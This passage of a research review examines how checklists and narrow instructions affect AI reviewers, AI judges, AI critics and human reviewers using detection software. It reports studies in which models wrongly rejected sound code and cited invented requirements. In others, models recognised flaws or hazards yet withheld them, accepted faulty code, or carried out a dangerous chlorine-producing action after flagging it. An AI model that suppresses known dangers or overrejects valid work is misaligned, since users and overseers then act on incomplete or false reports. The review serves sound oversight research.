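DeepSeek-R1 improved from 7.8% to 9.3% on Python files but fell from 15.5% to 12.3% on C and C++ files. Yu and colleagues suggest that the broad categories interfered. Most of the Python defects were race conditions, in which a program's behavior depends on the timing of events, and the list had a closely related category, "Improper Interaction Between Multiple Entities". The C and C++ defects were more varied. One common kind was integer overflow, in which a number is too large for the space reserved for it,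 and the category "Incorrect Calculation" gives little help in finding it.

This explanation is plausible but untested. With the same list, GPT-4 improved from 8.0% to 11.7% on the C and C++ files, so broad categories do not interfere with every model. A list with narrower categories would be a good test.

Another possible explanation for GPT-4's improvement is that it found more known defects mainly because it reported defects more often. With the list, it was much more likely to report some defect (middle row of the table), and the researchers often could not tell whether the additional defects were real. Among the answers that reported any defect, the share pointing to the known one hardly changed, at 20% without the list and 22% with it.

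### One comment or several

Limiting the number of comments a model can make may hide flaws that it is able to find. In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the AI model DeepSeek-V3 review 1,438 changes to Go programs. They then had a second model revise the code in response to each comment, and counted a match if any comment led to exactly the revision the programmers had made. This test is so strict that even the original human reviewers' comments produced a match only 36.09% of the time.

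Asking for the single most important issue produced a match in 17.15% of cases. Asking for all issues increased the rate to 21.83%, with an average of 3.1 comments. Both prompts included the same list of 13 kinds of issue, from logic defects to naming conventions, so the list cannot explain the improvement.

The list itself seems to have made little difference. When the researchers removed it along with the accompanying guidelines, the match rate rose slightly, to 22.41%, and the model made fewer comments. In a more elaborate version of the system, removing the list alone lowered the match rate by 0.80 percentage points.

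Asking for every issue improves scores partly because a reviewer that makes three comments has more chances to match the human reviewer's, and the scoring does not penalize useless comments. But the additional comments included real findings. In one case, a programmer had begun a constant's name with an underscore, contrary to Go's conventions. When limited to one comment, the model suggested explaining what the constant was for. When asked for every issue, it made that suggestion first and then pointed out the naming problem, the issue the human reviewer had raised.

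Showing the model related code from elsewhere in the project raised the match rate to 25.59%. Pooling the comments it made with and without that code raised the rate to 28.00%. Pooling helps partly because the extra code can lead the model to miss problems it would otherwise flag. In one case, the model flagged that a revised test no longer checked for an error, but when it was also shown related code, all four of its comments only justified the change.

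A second attempt helps even with identical instructions. Sun and colleagues got 314 matches from one run without related code and 353 from pooling two such runs. Pooling one run with related code and one without it produced 403, so varying the information added matches beyond those gained from a second attempt.

The pooled reviews averaged 7.2 comments, which is a lot for a programmer to read about a small change. The researchers cut this to 3.4 without losing any matches by removing comments that led to no revision or to the same revision as an earlier comment. A team can therefore ask for many findings without showing all of them to a person.

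### More detailed instructions can cause overcorrection

None of these experiments measured how often the instructions led models to criticize sound work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* did, but it varied how much explanation models had to give, not a list of flaws to look for. The researchers asked models whether a program met its written requirements. One prompt required only a yes or no, another also required an explanation, and the most detailed required an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

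On one set of programs, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct ones with the simplest prompt, 58.5% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2% with the most detailed prompt. The share of faulty programs it accepted fell from 2.4% with the simplest prompt to zero with the most detailed. Compared with the simplest prompt, the most detailed one prevented 4 wrongful acceptances and caused 77 more wrongful rejections. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of wrongful rejections rose much less, from 25.6% to 34.1%.

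The models explained nearly half of their wrongful rejections by claiming that the program's logic was faulty, often without giving an example of an input that would make it fail. In another 14%, they cited a requirement they had made up. A reviewer could catch many of these mistakes by asking for an input that makes the program fail and then running the program on it.

A list can reduce false accusations if it replaces a vague suspicion with a precise question. In the backtest experiment by Ulesov and colleagues, a list reduced them sharply, although without one, the model had accused almost every sound program.

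### Misjudging an item on the list

A checklist is only useful if the reviewer can apply its items correctly. In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges can do this. Each judge saw an instruction, an AI model's response and one criterion, such as a required format, and decided whether the response met it. The researchers scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which averages their accuracy on criteria the response met and their accuracy on criteria it did not, so guessing scores 50%.

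On the harder cases, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 56%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%. Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key, which AI models produced. People who checked a sample of 160 of its answers agreed with 85% of them.

AI judges were more accurate when they considered one criterion at a time. GPT-4.1 scored 82% with a separate request for each criterion and 70% when it judged the whole list at once. The test may exaggerate this gap because it included only criteria on which several AI judges had disagreed when working through a whole list.

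Asking for an explanation also improved accuracy, raising GPT-4.1's score on single criteria from 75% to 82%. Pan and colleagues had the judges explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. In the overcorrection experiments, which seem to contradict this result, GPT-4o had to give its verdict first and then defend it. The tasks also differed, so order may not be the whole explanation, but asking for reasons first is an easy precaution.

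Newer models apply individual items much more reliably. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on research reports and on records of AI systems working on code. Human annotators decided whether each piece of work met each criterion. The table gives balanced accuracy for three of the strongest models and the annotators' average accuracy before they resolved their disagreements.

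| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best model in each column was about as accurate as the annotators. But the researchers had removed ambiguous or unverifiable items, so judges would probably do worse with a carelessly written list.

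In most of the remaining mistakes, the judge either accepted partial evidence as satisfying the whole item or added conditions that the item did not contain. For example, one item required a coding assistant to keep its hidden instructions private. The assistant rightly refused to reveal a password-like key, but cited the hidden rule against revealing it. The judge passed the assistant because it had protected the key.

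Small error rates add up over a long list. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a problem on 5% of the items that a piece of work satisfies, and its mistakes are independent. With 20 items, the chance of at least one false alarm on flawless work is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Checking items separately can reduce these errors, but it takes more computation. Peng and colleagues tested six models, and every model became less accurate on coding records, often by ten points or more, when it judged four or five items at once. The effect on research reports was small and inconsistent. The coding records averaged about 49,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, so a judge checking 20 items separately would process nearly a million tokens.

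A second model could catch many of the first one's mistakes. The three models in the table scored similarly but tended to fail on different items, and their mistakes overlapped by an average of only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. Repeating a judgment three to five times and taking the majority answer also helped, but this cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time.

### Flaws the instructions leave out

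None of these experiments reported separate detection rates for listed and unlisted flaws. The tests of AI judges contained only listed items, and Yu and colleagues used categories so broad that few security defects fall clearly outside them. They acknowledge that their list could still cause models to miss defects outside it.

Alharbi's experiment came closest to measuring this loss, because some of the planted errors fell outside the three named checks. For example, some papers called a result statistically significant when its *p*-value was too high. Pixtral-Large found about two-thirds of these statistical errors with the ordinary request, which left plenty of room for a narrower instruction to reduce detection. Neither model found any of the reversed trends, so a narrower instruction could not have made that result worse.

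Alharbi reported only overall detection rates for the reviews with named checks, which could hide a loss on errors the checks didn't cover. If the checks covered 70% of the errors, the total would rise by 10.1 percentage points with a gain of 20 points on those errors and a loss of 13 on the others, or with a gain of 14.4 points and no loss. The models also never reviewed the original papers with the named checks, so the experiment did not test whether the checks increased false alarms.

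A breakdown by type of error would show a loss of unlisted findings but not its cause. Fang and colleagues found that their AI reviewer recorded some planted errors in its log but omitted them from the final review. If a list causes the same kind of omission, asking the model to report everything it detected might recover the missing findings. If the list stops the model from examining the relevant part of the work, that part will need a separate review without the list.

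## Do AI reviewers leave out what their instructions do not mention?

An AI reviewer with narrow instructions may leave out a flaw that it would otherwise have reported. Shin measured how often this happens by giving the same model the same input under an open instruction and a narrow one. If *R* is 1 when the response mentions a danger and 0 when it does not, the "inattentional gap" for that input is

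gap = *R*(open) − *R*(narrow).

Shin averaged the gap over inputs where the open response mentioned the danger. This average is close to the loss, *l*, for a one-item list.

### A nodule and a collapsed lung

The main experiment used 64 short radiology texts. Each described a lung nodule and one dangerous finding, such as free air under the diaphragm or a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air collapses a lung. Four models read every text under each of three instructions: work up the nodule in detail, report only the nodule and mention nothing else, or report all clinically significant findings. Two AI judges decided whether each response mentioned the dangerous finding, and Shin counted a mention only if both said yes.

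| Responses that mentioned the dangerous finding | Detailed work-up of the nodule | Only the nodule | All significant findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |

The zeros are expected, because a model that mentioned the other finding would have disobeyed its instructions. The first column matters more, because a request for a nodule work-up does not forbid a warning about a collapsed lung.

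The models usually did the work-up well enough to pass a test of that task alone. In a later run, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini completed it in about 90% of cases but omitted the dangerous finding in about 80%.

That run also suggests that the first figures for these two models were slightly too low. In the main experiment, the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each response, so they could have missed a warning near the end. In the later run, three weeks afterward, they read complete responses, and the two models mentioned the finding in 19% to 20% of cases. The models may also have changed in the meantime, but most of the omissions remained.

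The exact rates are also uncertain because Shin built the 64 texts by combining eight nodule descriptions with eight dangerous findings, which makes them much less varied than 64 real cases. Allowing for this, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 23% for GPT-4o and from 33% to 73% for Haiku. Shin spot-checked the AI judges' decisions, but no clinicians scored the responses.

A second set of 36 texts described the car ahead and one hazard, such as a child entering the road. The models mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of cases when asked for the status of the car ahead, and in 8% to 33% when told to report only that car. Shin attributes the smaller gap to the hazards being more striking. They may also have seemed more relevant, since a child in the road matters to anyone following another car, while free air under the diaphragm has little to do with a lung nodule.

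These experiments are good evidence that the loss can be large, but they cannot show when a list is worth using. The texts stated each danger plainly, and models given the open instruction already caught nearly all of them, so naming a danger could not have helped. With *g* at zero, break-even coverage is 100% for any model with a loss. Real flaws are usually harder to find, so a list could help more with them.

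### More questions, fewer omissions

Checklists usually ask about more than one thing, and Shin tested the effect of adding questions. Using 24 of the radiology texts, Shin asked for a general report or added one, two or three questions about the nodule. The models always mentioned the dangerous finding in the general report and almost never did with one question. Adding more questions did not make omissions more common. Haiku mentioned the finding in 0% of cases with one question and 88% with three, while the OpenAI models stayed at 0%.

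Responses averaged 189 characters with one question, 435 with two and 1,046 with three, compared with 1,770 for the general report. Shin concludes that the breadth of the requested output matters more than the number of questions. This is plausible for Haiku, but longer responses did not help the OpenAI models. Response length also rose with the number of questions, so a better test would keep the question the same and vary only the length of the answer.

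The result suggests that a long checklist may cause a smaller loss than a single narrow question, at least with some models. But Shin did not test a list of flaws, and the additional questions were all about the same nodule.

### A star on an X-ray

Shin also tested models on 12 chest images, adding a yellow star or a faint disc over the left or right lung of each to make 48 versions. Shin used two instructions, one to count the pairs of ribs and the other to describe everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial".

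GPT-4o never mentioned the star when counting ribs but mentioned it in 96% of its open descriptions. Sonnet mentioned it in 54% of its rib counts and 88% of its open descriptions. Shin later found that the image set contained duplicates and two images that were not X-rays, but excluding them barely changed the results.

The open instruction in this experiment was also a hint, because the star was the kind of artificial object it mentioned. The gap therefore reflects both how much a narrow task hurts and how much naming what to look for helps, as in the breast-mass experiment with radiologists.

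A hint can also cause false alarms. Shin gave the models 11 of the images without the star or disc. Under the open instruction, GPT-4o reported an artificial object in four of them, Sonnet in two, GPT-4o mini in one and Haiku in none. No model made this mistake while counting ribs. GPT-4o still reported an object much more often when there was one (86% of images, compared with 36%), so its open descriptions were not just guesses.

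In another experiment, asking about danger left one model unable to tell dangerous videos from safe ones. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sports to Safety*, showed models sports videos that stopped at the first sign of an accident, along with safe videos that stopped at the moment of most intense movement. When the researchers asked what was happening and what deserved attention, Doubao-Seed-1.8 warned of danger in 59% of the accident videos and 13% of the safe ones. When they asked whether there was any danger, it warned of danger in 88% of each. GPT-5's false alarm rate rose from 28% to 59%. An instruction that mentions danger can therefore appear to fix omissions when it has only made the model more likely to report danger, whether or not there is any.

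### Differences between models

Shin repeated the radiology test on three larger models, using 24 texts. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of cases, and once called it "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". It still mentioned the finding in 96% of cases when Shin forbade any other finding or safety caveat and said that including one would count as failure.

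GPT-5's result of zero is uncertain because many of its responses were empty after it used its whole output allowance on reasoning. Only nine texts had usable responses under both the work-up and the open instruction, so the data are consistent with a true rate as high as about one in three. The zero for the stricter instruction is based on 21 texts.

Shin argues that a model's family matters more than its size, perhaps because companies train their models to give different weight to following instructions and reporting dangers. The evidence is thin, because Shin tested only seven models from three companies, and Anthropic's largest model did much better than its smaller ones. Newer models have replaced most of those tested. The differences between models are also large enough that anyone using an AI reviewer should measure the gap for that model.

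### Blindness or obedience?

The models may simply have been following instructions. Shin replies that the basketball viewers also missed the gorilla because of an instruction. That is true, but the instructions may have affected the two differently. The viewers did not notice the gorilla, whereas a model may detect the collapsed lung and leave it out because nobody asked about it.

Some of Shin's results fit obedience better than a failure to notice. Opus 4.8 wrote that its warning went beyond the request, so it had clearly picked up both the finding and the restriction. Haiku reported more when it was given more questions, unlike people, who noticed less when their counting task was harder. But neither result shows what happened inside GPT-4o when it gave no warning.

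Asking a model afterward whether it saw anything else would not show what it noticed during the original review. A person has to answer from memory, but the model still has the text and can read it again, which amounts to a new open-ended review. Researchers need evidence from the original review, such as the model's written reasoning or its internal activity.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models' written reasoning with the separate answers that followed. The models were given an image and a request with a hidden flaw, such as a question about an object that was not in the picture. GPT-4o's reasoning identified the flaw in 40.9% of cases, but its answer did so in only 17.7%. The gap was 14.5 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and almost zero for four smaller open models.

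Both explanations seem to apply to GPT-4o. In at least 23% of cases it recognized the flaw but did not report it, and in 59% even its reasoning did not mention the flaw. Written reasoning can be incomplete, so some of that 59% may also be failures to report. The flaws were also in the request itself, unlike a second finding on a scan.

Current models still accept work while describing what is wrong with it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 55 faulty code changes at three levels of effort. The models accepted the faulty change in 290 of the 495 reviews. In 111 of those, the model named the defect that made the change faulty in its written feedback, in another 64 it named part of the defect, and in 106 it raised no concern.

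Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable. The models were instructed to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and for 32 of the 55 changes, the original request may not have required the behavior the researchers' tests checked. AI models also classified the feedback, and no person validated the results. Still, software that uses only the verdict would discard a warning the reviewer had written.

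Models can also take an action after recognizing that it is dangerous. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six models instructions that sounded harmless but were dangerous in the scene, such as preparing a buffer from bottles that turned out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Some tests asked only for an answer or a plan, while others had the model control a simulated robot. In 73% of the cases where a model chose the dangerous action, it had flagged the hazard first. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that the mixture would release chlorine gas, poured it anyway, and mentioned the gas in its final report. But when models worked step by step through the robot's controls, they did not mention the hazard at all in 32% of the unsafe cases.

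*MixRea* (2026) offers another explanation, that models have trouble combining what a question states with what it only implies. The best model it tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered consistently on only 42.8% of its multiple-choice questions. This explanation fits cases where the clue is subtle better than it fits Shin's radiology texts, which stated the danger outright.

Models also leave out problems when they have not been told to look at one thing. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for recommendations that relied on missing, false or unverifiable information. On average, the models raised the problem in 51.5% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 59.6%. When they raised it, they usually identified the cause correctly. *RPCBench* scored the final responses, so its results do not show how often the models recognized a problem without mentioning it.

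### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity can reveal information that appears in neither its reasoning nor its answer. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked models whether chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered no for all 432 X-rays on which radiologists had outlined one.

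The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to identify the condition from each model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.75 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 0.85 for Lingshu, a related model that detected most of the cases. The two failing models therefore carried some information about the condition, though less than Lingshu did. A probe can find information that a model never uses, so these scores don't prove that the two models used this information.

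Researchers could use the same method to test Shin's interpretation. They would train a probe on a model's internal activity under the open instruction, using texts with and without a dangerous finding, then apply it under the narrow instruction. If the probe still worked, the model would have registered the finding but left it out of its response. If the probe's score fell toward 0.5, the narrow task would probably have kept the model from processing the finding, although the model might also have represented it in a form the probe could not read. This test would need models that researchers can run themselves, because the commercial services Shin used do not expose internal activity.

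### Why the remedy depends on the cause

If a model detects a finding but does not report it, changing the requested output may be enough. The prompt could require a section for other concerns, and the overseer could read the written feedback as well as the verdict. If the narrow task keeps the model from processing the finding, the overseer needs to have it reread the material without that task. If a model misses a finding even when asked about it directly, like the two that missed every pneumothorax, the overseer needs a different model to check its work.

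A required section may work better than an optional one. When Yan and colleagues allowed o3 to ask a question before answering, it did so in only 14% of cases, and its success rate rose only from 31% to 33%. When they required a question, 95% of its questions concerned the hidden flaw. But every request in their test had a flaw, so they could not measure how many needless questions this rule would produce on sound requests.

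Shin had GPT-4o mini write a narrow report on each of 24 radiology texts, and it omitted the dangerous finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a second reviewer, then received each report with the original text and an instruction to flag any critical finding the report had omitted. It flagged all 24 omitted findings.

This success does not show why the first model failed, because a fresh reading works whether that model overlooked the finding or withheld it. It also adds little to the earlier result that a model given an open instruction catches almost everything in these texts. Shin did not test two simpler remedies: giving the first model an open instruction in a second pass, and adding a line about other urgent findings to the original request.

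Shin also ran the second reviewer on 24 texts with no dangerous finding, and it raised a false alert on three of them (12%). In one, it disputed the category and follow-up recommended for the nodule. In the other two, it flagged reassuring statements that the report had left out. It did not invent an emergency in any of them. With so few texts, the true rate of false alerts could be between about 3% and 32%.

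The false-alarm rate may be higher on real documents. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) compared three methods of finding omissions in AI-written clinical notes. On real notes rather than specially constructed ones, false alarms rose about eightfold for one method, sevenfold for another and by half for the third. Detection rose too, and some of the supposedly complete notes may have had omissions nobody had found. Even so, a false-alarm rate measured on constructed notes is a poor guide to how many alerts people will have to check in practice.

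The second reviewer could also compare the report with the original text, which some AI critics cannot do. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested a harder task, in which models corrected answer keys without a complete list of possible answers. Qwen2.5-72B caught 86% of the wrong answers the researchers had added but restored only 37.5% of the correct ones they had removed. It also proposed an average of more than five unjustified additions to each key that was already correct. A critic that sees only the first reviewer's report faces a similar problem, so it should receive the original material as well.

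## When software points out flaws, do people still look for others?

People who review work with software often start from a list the software has made for that item. An ordinary checklist names kinds of flaws that any item might have, whereas the software marks specific places where it has detected a possible flaw. The flaws it marks are on-list, and any it misses are off-list. A reviewer who trusts the software may also wrongly assume that an unmarked area is sound.

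### Cancers the software did not mark

For decades, radiologists have used computer-aided detection (CAD) software, which marks areas of a mammogram that might be cancer. A trained reader then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In a British trial, 50 readers examined 180 sets of mammograms both with and without the marks. On average, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they recalled. But the software missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to examine closely how readers handled its misses.

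Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore assembled a harder set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004). Thirty of the women had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those cancers. It put no marks on nine of those 20 cases and marked only the wrong areas on the other 11. Twenty readers from the trial examined the set with the software's marks, and 19 other readers later examined it without them.

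| Correct decisions | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, only wrong areas marked | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

At face value, the loss, *l*, was 25 percentage points for cancers the software didn't mark. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the mammograms, but even without those six, the detection rate was 33% when people had the software's marks and 54% when they didn't.

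However, the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The readers with marks recalled fewer women in every category, including those whose cancers the software had marked correctly, so they may have wanted more evidence before recalling anyone. A rough signal detection calculation can allow for this. If their threshold was higher by the amount the other rows of the table imply, they should have recalled about 30% to 35% of the women whose cancers had no marks. They recalled 21%, which suggests a further drop in recalls when the software marked nothing. The calculation gives no sign of a further drop when the software marked the wrong area.

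The readers had good reason to find an unmarked mammogram reassuring. In each of the original trial's three sets, only one or two cancers had no marks. In the new set, nine of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had warned the readers of the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks were more useful.

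Paying less attention to unmarked work can be sensible. Suppose 10 of 100 items have a serious flaw, and the software marks 9 of those 10 along with 30 of the 90 sound items. Only one of the 61 unmarked items has a flaw, so a reviewer with limited time should concentrate on the 39 marked ones. Giving unmarked work less attention becomes dangerous when the items contain a kind of flaw the software is bad at detecting, because its past record no longer applies.

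### Averages that hide the loss

In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the original trial, in which every reader had examined every case with and without the software's marks, which avoids the problem of comparing different groups. The marks raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less accurate readers, but lowered detection of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7) among the six most accurate readers. The software had failed to mark most of the hard cancers correctly.

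The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing the data. The six best readers may also have been partly lucky in their unaided session, although Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this explains the result. Still, a trial can find no average effect even if the software helps some readers and hinders others.

*The message matters* (2024) cites laboratory experiments by Drew and colleagues and by Kunar and colleagues in which people were more likely to miss a cancer when the software failed to highlight it than when they had no software.

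A reader may miss a flaw the software didn't mark because they never looked at that area, or because they looked and decided that nothing was wrong. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) reports evidence for the second explanation. In one experiment, people more often mistook a cancer for a harmless mass when the software's cue was wrong. The same laboratory found this effect in some, but not all, of its other experiments, so misleading cues may affect the search, the judgment or both.

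Readers are less willing to recall patients when the software marks nothing, but marks can also make them more willing. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers found between screenings. With the software, they caught 42% of the cancers instead of 32%, but recalled 24% of the healthy women instead of 17%. These rates imply that they were almost equally able to tell cancers from healthy cases (a signal detection sensitivity of 0.51 with the software and 0.50 without), so they seem mainly to have lowered their threshold for recall. The software had marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases, which may have encouraged the additional recalls.

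### Reading first and seeing the marks second

One possible safeguard is to have radiologists search an image before they see any of the software's marks. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) explains that this lets them complete their usual systematic search, whereas marks visible from the start may change how they search.

The British readers had been told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, yet the apparent loss still occurred. Some may have ignored the instruction. Others may have searched properly, noticed something suspicious, and dismissed it when they saw that the software had not marked it. Alberdi and colleagues suspect that this happened at least some of the time.

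Under a stricter procedure, readers would record their findings before the software's marks appear and could then use the marks only to add findings. They could not drop a finding because the software had not marked it. Readers might still search less carefully if they knew that software would check the same images afterward. To measure this, researchers would need a comparison group that expected no software check. Experiments on diagnostic lists gave conflicting results about the best order, so researchers should test this procedure before anyone relies on it.

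### A trial with modern AI

The software in these older experiments was much less accurate than current AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the system sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. It also highlighted suspicious findings, according to an account of the trial by RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

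Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that emerged between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women versus 1.76), though that difference could easily be due to chance. According to Lund University, which ran the trial, AI also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

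The trial is strong evidence that AI can improve screening overall. But its figures combine the cancers the AI marked with those it didn't, so detection of unmarked cancers could still have fallen, though by less than detection of marked ones rose.

Clinical trials have trouble measuring such a loss directly because, as *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) points out, nobody knows that a radiologist has missed a cancer unless it appears later. In a randomized trial, researchers could partly solve this by running the same AI on stored mammograms from the group screened without it, identifying the known cancers in both groups that the AI would not mark, and comparing how often radiologists caught them. The comparison would still mix the AI's effect on radiologists with the effect of having fewer readers, since an unmarked cancer in the AI group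 would often have had one reader instead of two.

### People working with an AI critic

An AI critic points out possible flaws in text or code, much as CAD marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from an AI model, with duplicates removed, and could adopt one with a click or write their own. People who saw the critiques reported about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone.

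To check that people weren't just accepting bad suggestions, the researchers included summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. People given critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for people without them. The writers judged 71% of the assisted group's criticisms valid, almost the same as 73% for the unassisted group.

Most of the assisted group's criticisms came from the model. They adopted about as many of its criticisms as unassisted people found in total, which implies that they wrote only about half as many of their own as the unassisted group did. This drop is not necessarily a loss, because people don't need to write down a flaw that the model has already described. The assisted group also spent slightly longer on the task, so they did not use the critiques to finish early.

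The experiment did not separate hidden flaws that the model had raised from those it had missed, so the overall increase of 18 percentage points could include a drop in how often people found the missed ones. If the model raised half of the hidden flaws, for example, the increase could reflect a gain of 36 points on those flaws and no change on the rest, or a gain of 50 points on those and a loss of 14 on the rest. Saunders and colleagues released the hidden flaws, the critiques that people saw and the criticisms that people submitted, so other researchers could select the summaries for which no critique raised the hidden flaw and compare how often each group found it.

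*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors had planted some of the bugs, while others occurred naturally and had already been noticed by a human rater. The contractors who reviewed the code had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did.

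In another part of the experiment, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. On natural bugs, these human-AI teams wrote much more complete reviews than people alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT but more than people alone.

People often kept or deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added new ones, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing bad comments. If people and the critic had searched independently, the teams should have found more bugs than either would alone. For example, a hypothetical critic that finds 70% of bugs and a person who finds 30% would together find 79%, because they would both miss only 21% (0.3 × 0.7).

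The contractors may have added little because they stopped searching, because CriticGPT had already raised the bugs they would have found, or because they deleted some correct comments. McAleese and colleagues did not separately report how often the contractors found bugs that CriticGPT had missed, so we cannot tell from their results which of these explanations apply.

Their method of planting bugs suggests a good way to measure the loss. They asked contractors to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts, so the critic could sometimes catch a bug it missed at other times. Researchers could give one group of reviewers a critique that raised the bug, a second group a critique that missed it, and a third no critique. Comparing the second and third groups would show the loss.

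CriticGPT also flagged problems in some answers that a human had rated "flawless". A second person who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that there was a substantial problem. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap overstates the benefit of showing people the critique, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with.

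Critics have improved greatly since 2024, so they leave fewer flaws for people to find. The flaws they still miss may be ones that people also find difficult, just as the diagnosis software tended to fail on the same patients as doctors. People might then catch few of these flaws even without a critic, which would limit how many more they could miss when using one. But as critics improve, reviewers have more reason to trust them and less practice at finding what they miss.

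### Red flags that auditors saw but did not pursue

Even when software displays a warning, people may not act on it. Auditors increasingly use data analytics, such as charts that compare a company's sales with other figures, and often take over tests that a colleague designed. *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023) studied whether auditors follow up fewer red flags when they did not help design the test.

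In one experiment, 173 experienced auditors in the Netherlands examined a fictional company with growing sales. Four of five charts supported the growth, but the fifth showed a sharp fall in measures such as the number of employees and the size of the company's facilities, a possible sign of fraud. One group planned what data to use and made one of the four supporting charts before receiving all five. A second group learned that a colleague had made the charts. A third group also read a memo describing the colleague's work, including the hours spent on each step. A fourth group had the same underlying data but no charts.

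| | Helped design the charts | Inherited them | Inherited them with a memo | No charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted more testing | 54% | 26% | 34% | – |
| Pursued the red flag with a manager or the client | 37% | 21% | 47% | 53% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they noticed the red flag, but auditors who inherited the charts pursued it much less often than auditors with no charts (21%, compared with 53%). They resembled the AI reviewers that recognized a problem but did not report it. Auditors who had helped design the charts did about as well as those without them and spent less time examining the data, so the result does not show that the charts should be removed.

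The memo is an easy remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In an NC State press release (2025), Brazel calls the 34% who wanted more testing "substantially better" than the rate without a memo, but the 2023 draft found no statistically significant difference between that 34% and the 26% without one. The increase in auditors who pursued the red flag, from 21% to 47%, was significant and is the better reason to try a memo. The abstract of the published version (2026) also concludes that such a memo reduces the harm from inheriting a test.

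Li and colleagues attribute the difference between designing and inheriting a test to psychological ownership, the feeling that the test is one's own. Auditors who helped design the charts reported somewhat more of this feeling, but in the draft it did not explain the memo's effect. The memo may instead have helped by reminding auditors that someone had put work into the charts.

The red flag was on one of the charts, so the experiment measured how auditors treat a listed warning, not whether they search for unlisted ones. A memo about how a colleague built a test may do little to prompt that search. A memo explaining what the test cannot detect would address unlisted warnings more directly, but Li and colleagues did not try this.

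False alarms can also discourage follow-up. In an experiment, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that practicing auditors applied little professional skepticism to red flags from data analytics when the false-alarm rate was high. An AI critic that makes many groundless complaints could have the same effect on the people who check its work. Reducing those complaints should make people more willing to investigate the rest, but it may also make them more confident that unmarked work is sound.

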